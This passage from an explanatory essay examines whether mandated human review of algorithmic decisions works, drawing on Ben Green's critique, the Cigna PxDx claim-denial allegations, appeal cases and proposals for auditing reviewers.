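Ben Green, who worked on one of the experiments in which people estimated defendants' risk, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment, in which professionals followed biased advice as readily as fair advice, supports this. Green also argued that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend an algorithm used alone can point to the person who checks it, and both the agency and the software's vendor can then blame that person for the algorithm's mistakes.

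Cigna is a private company, but the allegations against it fit Green's second objection. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said that some colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. If the allegations are true, doctors' signatures let Cigna reject claims in bulk while appearing to meet a requirement for medical review.

Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and decide whether to approve it. In the refund workflow, this would mean measuring how often the employee catches realistic errors before telling anyone that a human checks the payments.

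Defenders of review can answer that even a weak requirement gives people something to enforce. The Cigna patients' claim that a doctor should have made the decision survived even though their claim for money failed. Without Article 22, Uber's drivers would have found it harder to make the company account for its risk team. A person can also consider facts that the software has no field for, as the independent doctor did in van Terheyden's case.

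That is a better argument for a right to appeal than for a routine signature. Van Terheyden's claim had gone through one Cigna doctor before he received the denial, and another rejected his first appeal. He succeeded when someone outside the company read his record. He was also unusually persistent, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 would have stood without another review.

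Appeals also come late. Van Terheyden waited seven months after his test for a favourable review, and the drivers waited two and a half years for their ruling. Green's proposal would require the evidence before anyone lost money or work. It is compatible with a right to appeal, and the failures that appeals uncover could serve as evidence about whether the oversight works. But private companies have no obvious equivalent of the public approval he proposes, so a regulator would probably have to examine their evidence instead.

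### How common token review is

Nobody can estimate from these cases how many review stages are rubber stamps. Each case became public because somebody had a strong reason to pursue it and got information that companies normally keep private. A customer who receives too large a refund won't sue, so mistakes like the one about the broken cup are especially unlikely to reach a court. Careful reviews rarely lead to a lawsuit about the reviewer, and many disputes are settled before a judge establishes what the reviewer did.

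Other insurers may have used systems like Cigna's. Muney said his team had built a similar one at UnitedHealthcare, another insurer, and other insurance executives told ProPublica that such systems existed throughout the industry. UnitedHealthcare said its technology makes fast decisions that comply with the law, but did not directly address whether it had a similar system. Even if the executives are right, those systems might give doctors more information or more time than Cigna's did.

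A regulator could get a better estimate by choosing companies at random and mixing known errors into their reviewers' queues, much as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms. Records of review times would be easier to collect and can expose the worst cases, since 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. But they would miss reviewers who take their time and still overlook errors, as the students did when they checked circuit boards after a robot.
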